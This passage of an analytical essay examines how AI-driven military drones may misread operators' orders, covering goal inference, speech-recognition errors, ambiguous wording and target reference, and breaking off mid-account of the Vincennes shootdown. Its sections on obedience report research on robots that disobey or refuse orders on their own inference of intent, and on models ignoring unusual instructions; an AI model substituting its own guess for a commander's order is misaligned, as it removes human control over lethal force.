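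Across 30 such puzzles, the software gave the correct gem an average probability of 0.74. A hundred human participants, each shown half the puzzles, averaged 0.67. Some puzzles do not contain enough information for anyone to be certain. With only the person's words, the software's average fell to 0.55, and with only the person's movements, it fell to 0.31. A drone usually has only words to go on, because an operator who sends one sentence from several kilometres away does nothing that the drone can watch. We can't tell from puzzles how large the loss would be in war, but the same pattern appeared in a simulated household, where the averages were 0.63 with both words and movements and 0.37 with words alone.

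Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found that a robot can mislead itself if it counts its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it has been standing still, it may infer that the person must want something that needs no help. Their software therefore learns only from what the person does. A drone needs the same precaution, or it could treat its own flight towards one of the trucks as evidence that the commander meant that truck.

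This method suits a helpful robot better than a weapon. A robot that is unsure of the goal can often do something useful for several possible goals, such as unlocking a door that leads to two gems. But few strikes would be right regardless of which truck the commander meant. The method also has to list all the possible goals, plans and commands, which is impossible when there are too many.

### What a language model does instead

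A large language model that turns an order into a plan does not compute these terms explicitly. It generates the plan one fragment of text at a time, using probabilities for the next fragment rather than for what the commander wants. The finished plan may give the coordinates of one truck and not mention the other. Engineers can prompt the model for a confidence estimate, but the estimate is also generated text, and someone would have to check it against cases where the right answer is known.

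The model might still be doing something equivalent to Bayesian updating internally. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses a 2022 mathematical result that an ideal text predictor, trained on a certain kind of artificial data, learns from examples in its prompt according to Bayes' rule. Experiments with small models support this, but the result depends on assumptions about the data and does not extend to every order a commander might type.

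Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained language models on the choices of a program that uses the rule to infer a user's preferences. Using probes, simple statistical tools that read information from a model's internal activity, they found the quantities in the rule in the trained models and recovered far less from the same model before this training. They studied a single task, for which the correct Bayesian answer can be calculated. They leave open whether their findings would hold where it can't be, as with most military orders.

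Other researchers keep the calculation outside the language model. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that it compares with its own. That system, Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog, keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. For each goal, a language model plays a user who has that goal, which yields the likelihood of what the real user has just said. The system then updates the probabilities and adds or removes goals as the conversation continues. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) similarly uses a language model to propose what someone might want and to estimate, in separate queries, how likely each action would be if each proposal were true.

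With these hybrids, engineers don't have to write the list of goals by hand. The hybrids also produce numbers that an investigator can inspect after a bad strike to see whether the correct truck was missing from the list, had too low a prior, or scored lower than another target because of the order's wording. These numbers still come from a language model and may be wrong.

The explicit calculation may not give better answers than a good model on its own. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images as well as text, scored only 0.29 on the key puzzles, but it belongs to a much older generation of models and was given only the final frame of each scene. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) cites a more recent system, Tomcat, which does not use Bayes' rule and instead gives a language model a few worked examples before giving it an incomplete instruction to interpret. Tomcat matched human participants on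 a test built for the purpose.

A model's training can also outweigh the words of its instructions, much as an extreme prior would. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, tend to replace unusual conditions in a problem with more familiar ones, even when they can follow the instruction. One model complicated a simple problem by assuming a second card. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) tested a warning in the prompt that the problem contained an unusual condition. This was sometimes enough, but models often drifted back to the familiar pattern as they went on writing. Both papers used puzzles and mathematics problems, so they don't show how often models do this with military orders. Unusual orders would be most at risk, such as an order to ignore a tank and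 destroy the truck beside it.

### A goal and a mistake can look the same

All of these methods must assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the actions. A machine might watch a commander long enough to predict every order perfectly. The commander may want to win and be fairly good at it. But the same orders would come from a commander who wanted to lose and was as bad at losing as the first was good at winning. They would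 also come from someone who wanted nothing and gave orders by reflex, or from someone who wanted exactly what happened each time, including the strike that hit the commander's own lorries. More observation cannot separate these explanations, because each already predicts every order.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the explanation that the commander wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that the commander wants to win, because the program only has to reverse the sign of the goal and of the planner. The explanation that the commander wanted everything that happened is simpler than either, because it needs no account of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this last point, but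 they argue for it, partly on the grounds that nobody has found a simple theory of human irrationality.

The result assumes that the machine starts with no view about how people plan. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared "normative assumptions" that people did not learn from observation. Engineers can build such assumptions into a weapon, for example by having it treat any order to fire on the commander's own position as a slip of the tongue. This would usually be right, but a commander whose position is being overrun may mean the order.

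An operator's words help a machine infer what the operator wants only if the machine assumes something about how the two are related. Speaking is also behaviour, so when a commander says "I meant east", the machine must assume that the commander is sincere and has not misspoken again. These assumptions are usually safe. They belong in the likelihood term of the formula, which has to include the chance of a slip such as "west" for "east".

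*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an AI agent's beliefs about the world can also be only partly identified from its behaviour. The same problem arises with a human commander. A commander may order a truck destroyed out of a belief that it carries ammunition or that it blocks the road, and the order is the same in both cases. Once the truck drives off the road, whether it is still a target depends on which belief prompted the order.

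*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. An operator in the first weeks with a new weapon is still learning which phrases work, so this assumption is unlikely to hold. The software may also give no sign that its assumptions are wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when a person does not decide in the way the method assumes, the method still has a well-defined reward function to find, but that function may not be the person's own.

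### Operators who are not teaching

People sometimes choose their words or actions to make their meaning clear to a listener. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that the others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. A machine can make the same kind of inference, but it is reliable only if the person took care to make their meaning clear.

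Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the risk with a robot that watches someone walk to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is also allowed, a person who only wants to get somewhere will choose grass or pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching the robot will always choose the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, what the robot infers depends on which kind of person it assumes it is watching. A robot that began undecided and assumes the person is only trying to get somewhere will raise its estimate of the chance that grass is forbidden from one half to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it will become certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it.

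The same assumption would change the result for the two trucks. A commander who took care to distinguish them would have said "east of the tower" for the caterer's truck. If the machine assumes such care, it might lower the likelihood of "east of the airfield" for that truck from 0.6 to 0.1. The probability that the commander meant the truck by the fence then rises from 0.66 to 0.92, although the machine has received no new information. This increase is unfounded if the commander didn't know there was a second truck.

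Milli and Dragan call a robot "literal" if it assumes that people are simply pursuing their goals, and "pedagogic" if it assumes that they are teaching. A literal robot still infers goals rather than just carrying out the words. They proved that a pedagogic robot paired with a person who is not teaching never does better than a literal robot paired with a person who is teaching. The proof assumes that the person and robot want the same outcome, that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that teaching never makes matters worse. A literal robot is then the best partner for someone who is not teaching, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help. If that person starts teaching the literal robot, the pair does at least as well as before.

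They then tested the idea on records of 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. The experimenters had told some of the people that a learner would watch their route. As the proof predicts, wrongly assuming that a person was teaching was the worse error. But the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people are inconsistent teachers. Only 70 percent of those who were supposed to teach took routes that fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. This inconsistency accounted for only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

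Milli and Dragan showed that a model can predict people better and still infer their goals worse, so a better model of how people talk may not stop a machine from misreading them. In a version of their nine-item example, a commander orders three strikes on a tanker, calling it "the tanker" twice and "the blue truck" once, and six strikes on a van, calling it "the van" four times and "the blue truck" twice. One model has these frequencies exactly right. Another wrongly expects the commander to call the van "the blue truck" two times in three. Both models start from equal priors. When the commander says "the blue truck", the accurate model gives each vehicle a probability of 0.5, while the inaccurate one gives the van 0.67. The inaccurate model's inference is better because two of the three "blue truck" orders meant the van.

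The equal priors are wrong because the commander targets the van twice as often. The inaccurate model's error cancels this one out, so it infers the target better. Testers therefore need to score the inferred target directly, because an army that chose its software by how well it predicts operators' phrasing could choose a program that interprets orders worse.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them assume that people are teaching. Armies already train soldiers to give orders in fixed formats, and could train operators to mention whatever distinguishes the target from its neighbours. But a teacher also needs to know what the learner has misunderstood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the standard results on efficient teaching assume the teacher knows this. Its robot therefore tells the human teacher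 something about what it has learned, choosing the statement that most efficiently corrects the teacher's beliefs about the robot.

### Obeying the order or acting on a guess

Programmers had trouble with software that guessed what they meant long before anyone gave orders to a drone. In 1968 Warren Teitelman added an error-correction facility called "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) to the programming system that became Interlisp, according to Xerox PARC's *Background and Acknowledgements*. Interlisp's *DWIM* explains that the facility ran whenever the system hit an error while evaluating an expression, and tried to correct it using the context and the user's earlier mistakes. It could change BANNANNA to BANANA, for example. But *Medley Forgiveness*, a chapter in the Interlisp primer *Medley for the Novice*, warns that DWIM sometimes altered expressions against the user's wishes. If it did not recognise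 the name MY-FUNCTION, it might treat the hyphen as a minus sign and try to subtract FUNCTION from MY.

A more harmful guess appears in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang. According to its entry *DWIM*, Teitelman added the feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. A colleague there typed "delete *$" to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no backup files, so the software guessed at another meaning. According to FOLDOC, a computing dictionary that reprints the entry, it began to delete every file on the disk, and the colleague stopped it after about half a dozen were gone. This is hacker folklore and may be exaggerated. If it is true, literal obedience would have done no harm, since there was nothing to delete. The Jargon File adds that Teitelman had designed DWIM around his own typing errors, and that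 it often miscorrected other people's.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) cites DWIM as an early attempt to act on what a user intends, and analyses when such attempts help. In its model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot chooses whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, and the person sometimes gives a poor order. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that best serves that estimate.

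If the second robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, because a robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders. The more erratic the person, the larger the eventual gain, though the robot takes longer to learn from erratic orders. The proof covers a simplified case in which one decision does not affect the next. It concerns averages, so it does not rule out a terrible result on a particular occasion.

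The advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that did not account for everything the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a commander orders drones to ignore an enemy truck on a bridge and attack one further up the road, because the army will need the bridge next week. If the software cannot represent the bridge's future value, it treats the order as a mistake and has the drones attack the nearer truck. In the simulations, giving the robot irrelevant considerations did much less damage, because it could learn to ignore them. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many considerations rather than too few, and that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

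That advice is harder to follow when orders are in plain language. In the 2017 model, an order names exactly one action, so a robot can always obey it without inferring anything. An order to destroy "the blue truck" doesn't specify which one to destroy when there are two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues encountered this problem when they built two robots that took requests literally, for comparison. One picked at random among the keys that fitted the request, and the other satisfied the request in whatever way took the least effort. 65 percent of the help the second robot chose was right, compared with 97 percent for the software that inferred the person's goal. A weapon that always chose the nearest matching truck would also be guessing, even if its designers called it strictly obedient.

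Recent work has considered robots that openly refuse orders instead of substituting another action. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark in which one robot obeys every command, to measure the harm of blind obedience, and another refuses whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity, and the robot can offer to fetch a dolly. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine able to refuse also needs a chain of command through which the user can override its objection. Such an override would have saved the bridge only if the drones had reported their objection before attacking, and it cannot work once they are out of contact.

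Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect an incomplete model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it can find any set of preferences under which each order would have been the best choice. A robot with an adequate model can nearly always find one. If the robot often fails, the person probably cares about something that the model leaves out, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this rule protected the robot when its model was incomplete and did not worsen its performance when the model was adequate.

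An army could run this check during exercises, where acting on a bad order kills nobody. But the check can reveal only considerations that affect the orders given in those exercises. If no exercise includes a bridge that the army will need later, the software may pass the check and still attack the truck on the bridge.

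## Errors in hearing and interpreting the words

A machine can infer what its operator wants only from the words it receives, which may differ from the words the operator spoke. Usually, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and a language model turns the text into a plan. The language model does not have the recording, so it treats a recogniser's mistake as part of the order unless the mistake makes no sense.

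Breaking Defense considers voice control probably the biggest challenge of the Orchestrator contest, because language models have improved the handling of typed commands far more than that of spoken ones. Voice control would still be useful to soldiers, because most people talk faster than they type, and troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

### From sound to text

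A recogniser can replace a word, drop one, or add one that nobody said. The standard measure of its accuracy, word error rate, counts all three alike:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) / words spoken

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, reports that Google's Gemini replaced 2.1 words, dropped 1.1 and added 3.7 for every 100 words of English spoken in quiet conditions. The researchers checked the output against a script, so the speakers may have actually said some of the added words. In ten other languages, Gemini replaced 7.8 words in every 100.

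Drone operators use words that seldom come up in dictation. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) reports logs from a voice-controlled swarm in which "drone" was transcribed as "drown" or "drum", "waypoint" as "eight point", and "show feed" as "Sophie". Numbers and colours, which operators need for naming vehicles and targets, were replaced by words that sound the same, such as "to" for "two" and "blew" for "blue". These errors are easy to catch because they make no sense as drone commands. Errors that produce a plausible command are more dangerous. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty".

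Air traffic control is closer to a military radio net than dictation is, because controllers give short orders by radio in largely standard phrases. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 transmissions from the ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport. A language model had to identify the action each speaker wanted and the critical details, such as the aircraft's callsign, the runway and the point where the aircraft must stop. GPT-4o-mini got the action and every critical detail right for 16 percent of the transmissions when it was given correct transcripts, and for none when the transcripts came from any of five speech recognisers. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and a newer one would do better, but no language model can reliably restore a callsign that is missing from the transcript.

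Retraining the recogniser helps. *ASTRA* (2026) cites a version of OpenAI's Whisper, retrained on controllers' speech, that had a word error rate of 1.19 percent on one set of clean recordings. A military could do the same with its own phrases, but recordings of frightened people would be harder to collect. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, describes how speakers under stress fall back on the dialect they grew up with. Someone who speaks standard English at work may switch to Jamaican Patois when their house is flooding, so a recogniser trained on standard English is least accurate in emergencies, when accuracy is most important.

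People also mishear radio messages. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), volunteers transcribed speech less accurately as bursts of transmission errors grew longer on one digital radio standard, though not on another. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that software labelled pilots' intentions accurately from radio calls despite fairly high word error rates. A pilot's general intention can be clear despite several wrong words, but a strike order also depends on exact details, and one wrong digit in the coordinates can move the target to another village.

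### Orders that nobody gave

Some speech recognisers write fluent text when nobody is speaking. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 recordings through the recogniser Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings averaged about ten seconds and came from research interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed from each other and were longer than what the person had said. They confirmed by hand that 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent, had transcripts with invented phrases or sentences. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence or false claims about people. When one speaker described a boy about to take an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings.

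The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text from rival services run by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had counted the rivals' inventions only among the recordings on which Whisper had already failed.

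Later tests found the problem in other companies' models too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers wrote text for between 25 and 36 percent of noise-only recordings, while the researchers' own system did so for 4.5 percent. The rate depends heavily on the sounds that the testers choose. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3 percent of speechless recordings in one 2025 study, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87 percent for the same model in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and cut it to 27 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity, with little loss of accuracy on real speech.

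A recogniser is unlikely to invent a complete strike order out of static. In the 2025 study, the invented text was often repeated acknowledgements, fillers or phrases that sounded like subtitles. But an invented acknowledgement could be deadly if it comes right after a drone's request for permission to strike. Koenecke and colleagues found that recordings with a larger share of non-speech were more likely to produce invented text. A push-to-talk radio, which transmits only while the operator holds down a button, would remove much of the silence, but not the operator's pauses while the button is down.

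### A missing "not"

The order "Do not fire on the trucks by the bridge" has nine words, so a recogniser that drops one of them has a word error rate of one in nine, or 11 percent. Dropping the first "the" leaves the order's meaning unchanged, but dropping "not" turns it into an order to fire. Without "not", the remaining words still form a normal English sentence, so they give the language model no evidence that a word is missing.

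In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) tested how the effect of a transcription error depends on the kind of word it changes. They made matched edits to 210 requests to a software assistant, changing a different kind of word each time. The share of requests that led to the correct action fell by 2.9 percentage points when they changed a minor word such as "the", by 21.9 points when they changed a number, and by 25.7 points when they changed a negation. Among errors that speech recognisers had made on their own, the assistant took the wrong action in 20 of 42 cases with an error in a negation and in 19 of 201 with an error in a minor word. This comparison is rough because some of those transcripts had other errors too. The study used synthetic speech and small language models. A larger model might notice more errors from context, but an order misheard as "do fire on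 the trucks" contains little context that would reveal the error.

Background noise can cause this kind of damage while barely affecting the word error rate. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) played 272 simulated medical consultations to Whisper, with and without added noise, and had a language model write structured notes from the transcripts. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In one example, a patient says they don't see a circular rash, the transcript omits the negation, and the notes record a rash. Another language model judged which notes were unsafe, using a reference that doctors had checked, so the share depends partly on that model. A military that chose its speech recogniser by word error rate could easily miss such a problem.

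Jiang and colleagues also tried a safeguard that deletes anything in the notes that no quotation from the transcript supports. It can remove a claim that the language model made up, but it can't restore a "not" missing from the transcript. Lu and colleagues would instead have testers grade each of a recogniser's errors by whether it affects only the wording, how a listener understands it, or the final outcome. This grading would place a lost "not" in a strike order among the worst errors and usually give almost no weight to a lost "the".

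### Correct words, wrong meaning

Even a perfect transcript of an order can have more than one meaning. Suppose a commander orders drones to "neutralize the observation post on the ridge" while a supply column passes below. In US Army doctrine, to "neutralize" an enemy is to make it incapable of interfering with an operation, so a smokescreen might be enough until the column has passed, but in everyday English, "neutralizing" people usually means killing them.

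Other military verbs have the same problem. To "suppress" a position is to stop it temporarily from doing its job, whereas a government that suppresses a revolt means to end it for good. In military doctrine, to "secure" a bridge is to prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying it. A machine that understood "secure" as "get hold of" might attack people who were merely standing on the bridge. Engineers should give the language model a glossary of official definitions, but soldiers also use these words in their everyday senses, and the glossary will mislead the machine whenever they do.

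The order "Only attack trucks on the north road after dark" is ambiguous because of "only". It could mean that the drones may attack only trucks on the north road, and only after dark. It could also mean that they must wait until dark to attack trucks on the north road, while earlier orders still allow attacks on trucks elsewhere at any hour. If a truck appears on the south road at noon, the drones must leave it alone under the first reading but may destroy it under the second. A speaker can often make the meaning clear by stressing "north road" or "dark", but an ordinary transcript does not record stress. "Not" can also be ambiguous. "Do not fire because the truck is moving" may forbid firing, or may mean only that the truck's movement is not a good enough reason to fire.

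An ambiguous pronoun can change when a weapon fires, as well as what it fires at. Suppose a commander tells a group of armed drones, "Our scouts are watching the trucks. If they move, open fire." The commander probably means that the drones should fire if the trucks try to leave. But "they" could also mean the scouts, since it would be safe to shoot once they had left. Drones that follow the first reading could kill the scouts if the trucks start moving while the scouts are still beside them. If the scouts leave first, drones that follow the second reading will attack trucks that the commander wanted to watch for longer. General knowledge about scouts and trucks does not show which reading is correct, because both make military sense.

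### The order to hold at Line Bravo

DIU's sample order is to hold position, conserve battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", and it has at least two readings. Suppose a pickup truck carrying four armed men crosses the line while the radio is jammed.

"Unless" might apply to all three instructions, so that none of them holds once the truck crosses the line. The machine may then infer that the commander wants the line defended, and the drones leave their positions, use up their batteries chasing the truck, and attack it.

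Alternatively, "unless" might apply only to the waiting. The drones then stay where they are and keep saving power and trying to report the truck. They use force only if their rules of engagement allow it, for example in self-defence, so the four men may drive on unharmed.

The order never mentions firing, so the cautious reading fits its words better. But the aggressive reading is also plausible, because a commander may draw a line on a map to show where a defence begins, and a sentry who let armed men drive past might have to explain why.

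"Threat" is a different problem, because the commander may never have decided exactly what counts as one. The men may be enemy soldiers, an allied militia or farmers guarding their sheep. More context can help a machine choose between two meanings of "unless", but it can't settle a definition that the commander hasn't. Engineers could substitute one that is easier to check, such as any vehicle with a mounted weapon, but that would exclude men on foot with rocket launchers and might include a returning allied patrol. Even "crosses" can cause errors. If the enemy shells the drones from beyond the line, nothing has crossed it, so a machine that follows the words exactly will hold its position and save its battery while under fire.

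### The same order in other words

Two operators who want the same thing will often word their orders differently, and a reliable machine should give them the same result. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tested this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), using a war game in which a language model advises the US president during a confrontation with China over Taiwan. They wrote each point of the briefing in three ways that meant the same, and combined these at random into 20 briefings. They then gave the briefings to four OpenAI models, turning off the randomness in the models' output so that any differences in the advice came from the wording.

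They scored how much the models' answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, they altered sample texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. The reworded briefings produced advice that differed more than texts with the same meaning normally would.

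According to the paper's abstract, equivalent prompts can produce more inconsistency than random sampling does for most of the models. But in the detailed results, rewording the briefings caused significantly less variation than repeating the same briefing at the usual level of randomness. Rewording caused about as much variation as repetition at a low level of randomness for three of the four models, and less for GPT-4. Changing the crisis, the country or the adviser's role caused much larger differences. The researchers argued that these changes should not affect the decision either, but conceded that this was an assumption.

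The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Advising a president also allows many more reasonable answers than carrying out a strike order. In a related experiment, the models' advice varied less when they had to respond to a specific incident, which Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to the smaller range of options. They also cite one earlier study that found models responded inconsistently to equivalent prompts, and another that found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, except on some controversial topics.

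Their scoring method would not suit strike plans, because two plans that differ only in one digit of a coordinate could get a score near zero yet send the drones to different places. Testers who give a machine the same strike order in different words should instead compare the target, location, timing and limits in the resulting plans. Wang and colleagues scored the assistant's actions in roughly this way, although their edits imitated recognition errors rather than harmless changes of wording.

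### Fixed words and fixed forms

Long before they had language models, armies standardized the wording of orders to prevent mishearing and ambiguity. Radio operators say "niner" so that nobody mistakes nine for five. On US artillery radio nets, "repeat" is an order to fire again at the same target, so anyone who missed a message has to ask the sender to "say again".

American air defence units have three standard levels of permission to fire. "Weapons free" allows fire at anything not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. These phrases can lose a word to a radio dropout without becoming permission to shoot. Neither "weapons" nor "hold" alone permits firing, for example, whereas "hold fire" becomes "fire" if the radio cuts out during the first word.

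A fixed order form can also remove many of the ambiguities described above. It might have separate fields for the action, target, place, time and limits, with one official definition for each verb. The commander would have to enter "scouts" or "trucks" instead of "they", and to say whether "after dark" applied to one road or to every attack. A form helps less with vague conditions, because a commander can still enter "threat". It also can't stop a recogniser from turning "fifteen" into "fifty" if the form accepts both.

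Strict command formats reject many orders that a person would understand. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* reports that rigid grammar rules fail on errors such as "drone tool" for "drone two". The researchers instead use a small language model to work out which valid command the speaker probably meant. This saves the operator from repeating the order under fire, but the correction is a guess, and a wrong guess could send a valid command to the wrong drone.

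Standard phrases are also of limited use if a general-purpose language model interprets them. When Chang and colleagues gave newer models correct transcripts of the Changi transmissions, the best, GPT-5.1, got the action and every critical detail right only 42 percent of the time. Several models identified fewer than one runway in five. The models had no training for the task, so they may have made some of these errors because they were unfamiliar with the researchers' labels. A military would do better with software built to recognize its standard phrases and reject anything else.

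A fixed form such as "weapons hold" is quicker to say than almost any plain sentence with the same meaning. But fixed forms slow a commander down when he or she wants something they don't provide for, such as sparing a bridge because the army will need it next week. Operators also need training to use them, which DIU hopes to avoid. Strachan's *Team Players* quotes another of DIU's examples: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". The distance would fit easily into a form, but "avoid radar exposure" would not, because it could mean staying out of radar range entirely or just spending as little time there as possible. If the vessel's radar reaches beyond 20 kilometres, the drones may be unable to follow both instructions exactly, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Plain language lets the commander leave that decision to the machine, which is convenient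 but risky because, as Strachan points out, robots need precise instructions and language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions.

An army could accept plain language for movement and searching but require a fixed form for force. Strachan imagines a similar arrangement, in which a watch officer orders underwater drones to "Strike XRAY" and adds an authorisation code. Under such a rule, the order to hold at Line Bravo could never lead to an attack by itself, however the machine understood "unless". The drones would let the pickup pass, even if the four men turned out to be enemy soldiers. A commander who wanted the line defended would have to authorise that beforehand in the fixed form, specifying which vehicles or people the drones could attack.

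## Errors about which target the operator means

Even a fixed order form needs a field for the target. The commander can enter a description, a coordinate or a label, and the machine has to match that entry to the one object the commander means.

### From an entry to an object

A machine given a description such as "the blue truck" has to compare it with what its cameras show. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) describes how software might do this when one person controls several drones from a phone. The operator says "follow the red sedan". A model that processes language and images compares the phrase with a drone's live video and draws a box around one car. The software links the box to that drone's camera and tracks the car. The operator can inspect the box and accept it before the drone receives a command.

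Krishnan and Ting separate this step from the steps that interpret the sentence and position the drones. If one model did everything and a drone followed the wrong car, the operator could not tell whether the model had misread the words or lost track of the car. They concede that an error can still spread, because a box around the wrong car leads to a wrong plan for the drones. They propose this design but report no test results.

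When the operator gives a coordinate, the weapon does not need to recognise the target. It goes to that point on the ground and strikes whatever is there. Whether that is the intended target depends on how accurately the measuring device located the point and on whether sender and receiver use the same format. A label, such as "target 3" or the number a ship assigns to a radar contact, does not describe the object. The machine looks the label up in a table, which must hold the right entry at that moment.

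A machine makes a recognition error when it takes an object for something it is not, like the drone that took a green horsebox for a blue truck. It makes a reference error when it recognises the object correctly but the operator meant a different one, as with the caterer's blue truck by the control tower. A better camera would help with recognition errors but not with reference errors, and one with a longer range may make reference errors more likely because the machine will find more blue trucks.

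Most recognition tests check whether software can identify what is in a picture. A test of reference also needs a record of which object the speaker meant, and scenes in which the description fits several objects or none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 80 scenes with one matching truck, 10 with two and 10 with none. Software that always draws a box around the best match, and never makes a recognition error, will get all 80 of the single-match scenes right, about five of the scenes with two matches, and none of the scenes without a match. It will score about 85 percent overall, even though it guesses whenever two trucks match and picks a wrong target whenever the right one has driven away. Testers should therefore report the three scores separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues covered the case of several matches in their key puzzles, where "the red key" could mean any of three,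 but they used a simple game rather than video from a moving drone.

Armies made reference errors long before they had such software. The three American cases below show how a chain of people and equipment can lose track of which object an order or a report is about, and that people die when this happens. No AI model inferred anyone's intent in these cases, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a machine would pick the wrong target.

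### Track 4474

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes show that the Airbus climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it seven minutes later at 13,500 feet.

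The first mix-up was over the code that an aircraft's transponder sends in reply to a radio query. The Airbus sent the same civilian code, 6760, throughout its flight, but about three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification reported a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

The investigators traced this to the way his equipment worked. It accepted replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand. He had selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the Airbus, but the equipment kept accepting replies from the distance of the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied, and the equipment would have displayed its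 reply as if it came from the Airbus. The code was probably genuine but sent by another aircraft. This reference error about the signal led to a recognition error about the airliner, which a crew member tagged as an F-14 on the ship's large display.

The better-known mix-up involved track numbers, the four-digit numbers the navy gives radar contacts so that crews on different ships can refer to the same aircraft. The cruiser Vincennes first reported the Airbus as 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, reported it as 4131. The cruiser's computer matched both reports to one aircraft and switched to 4131.

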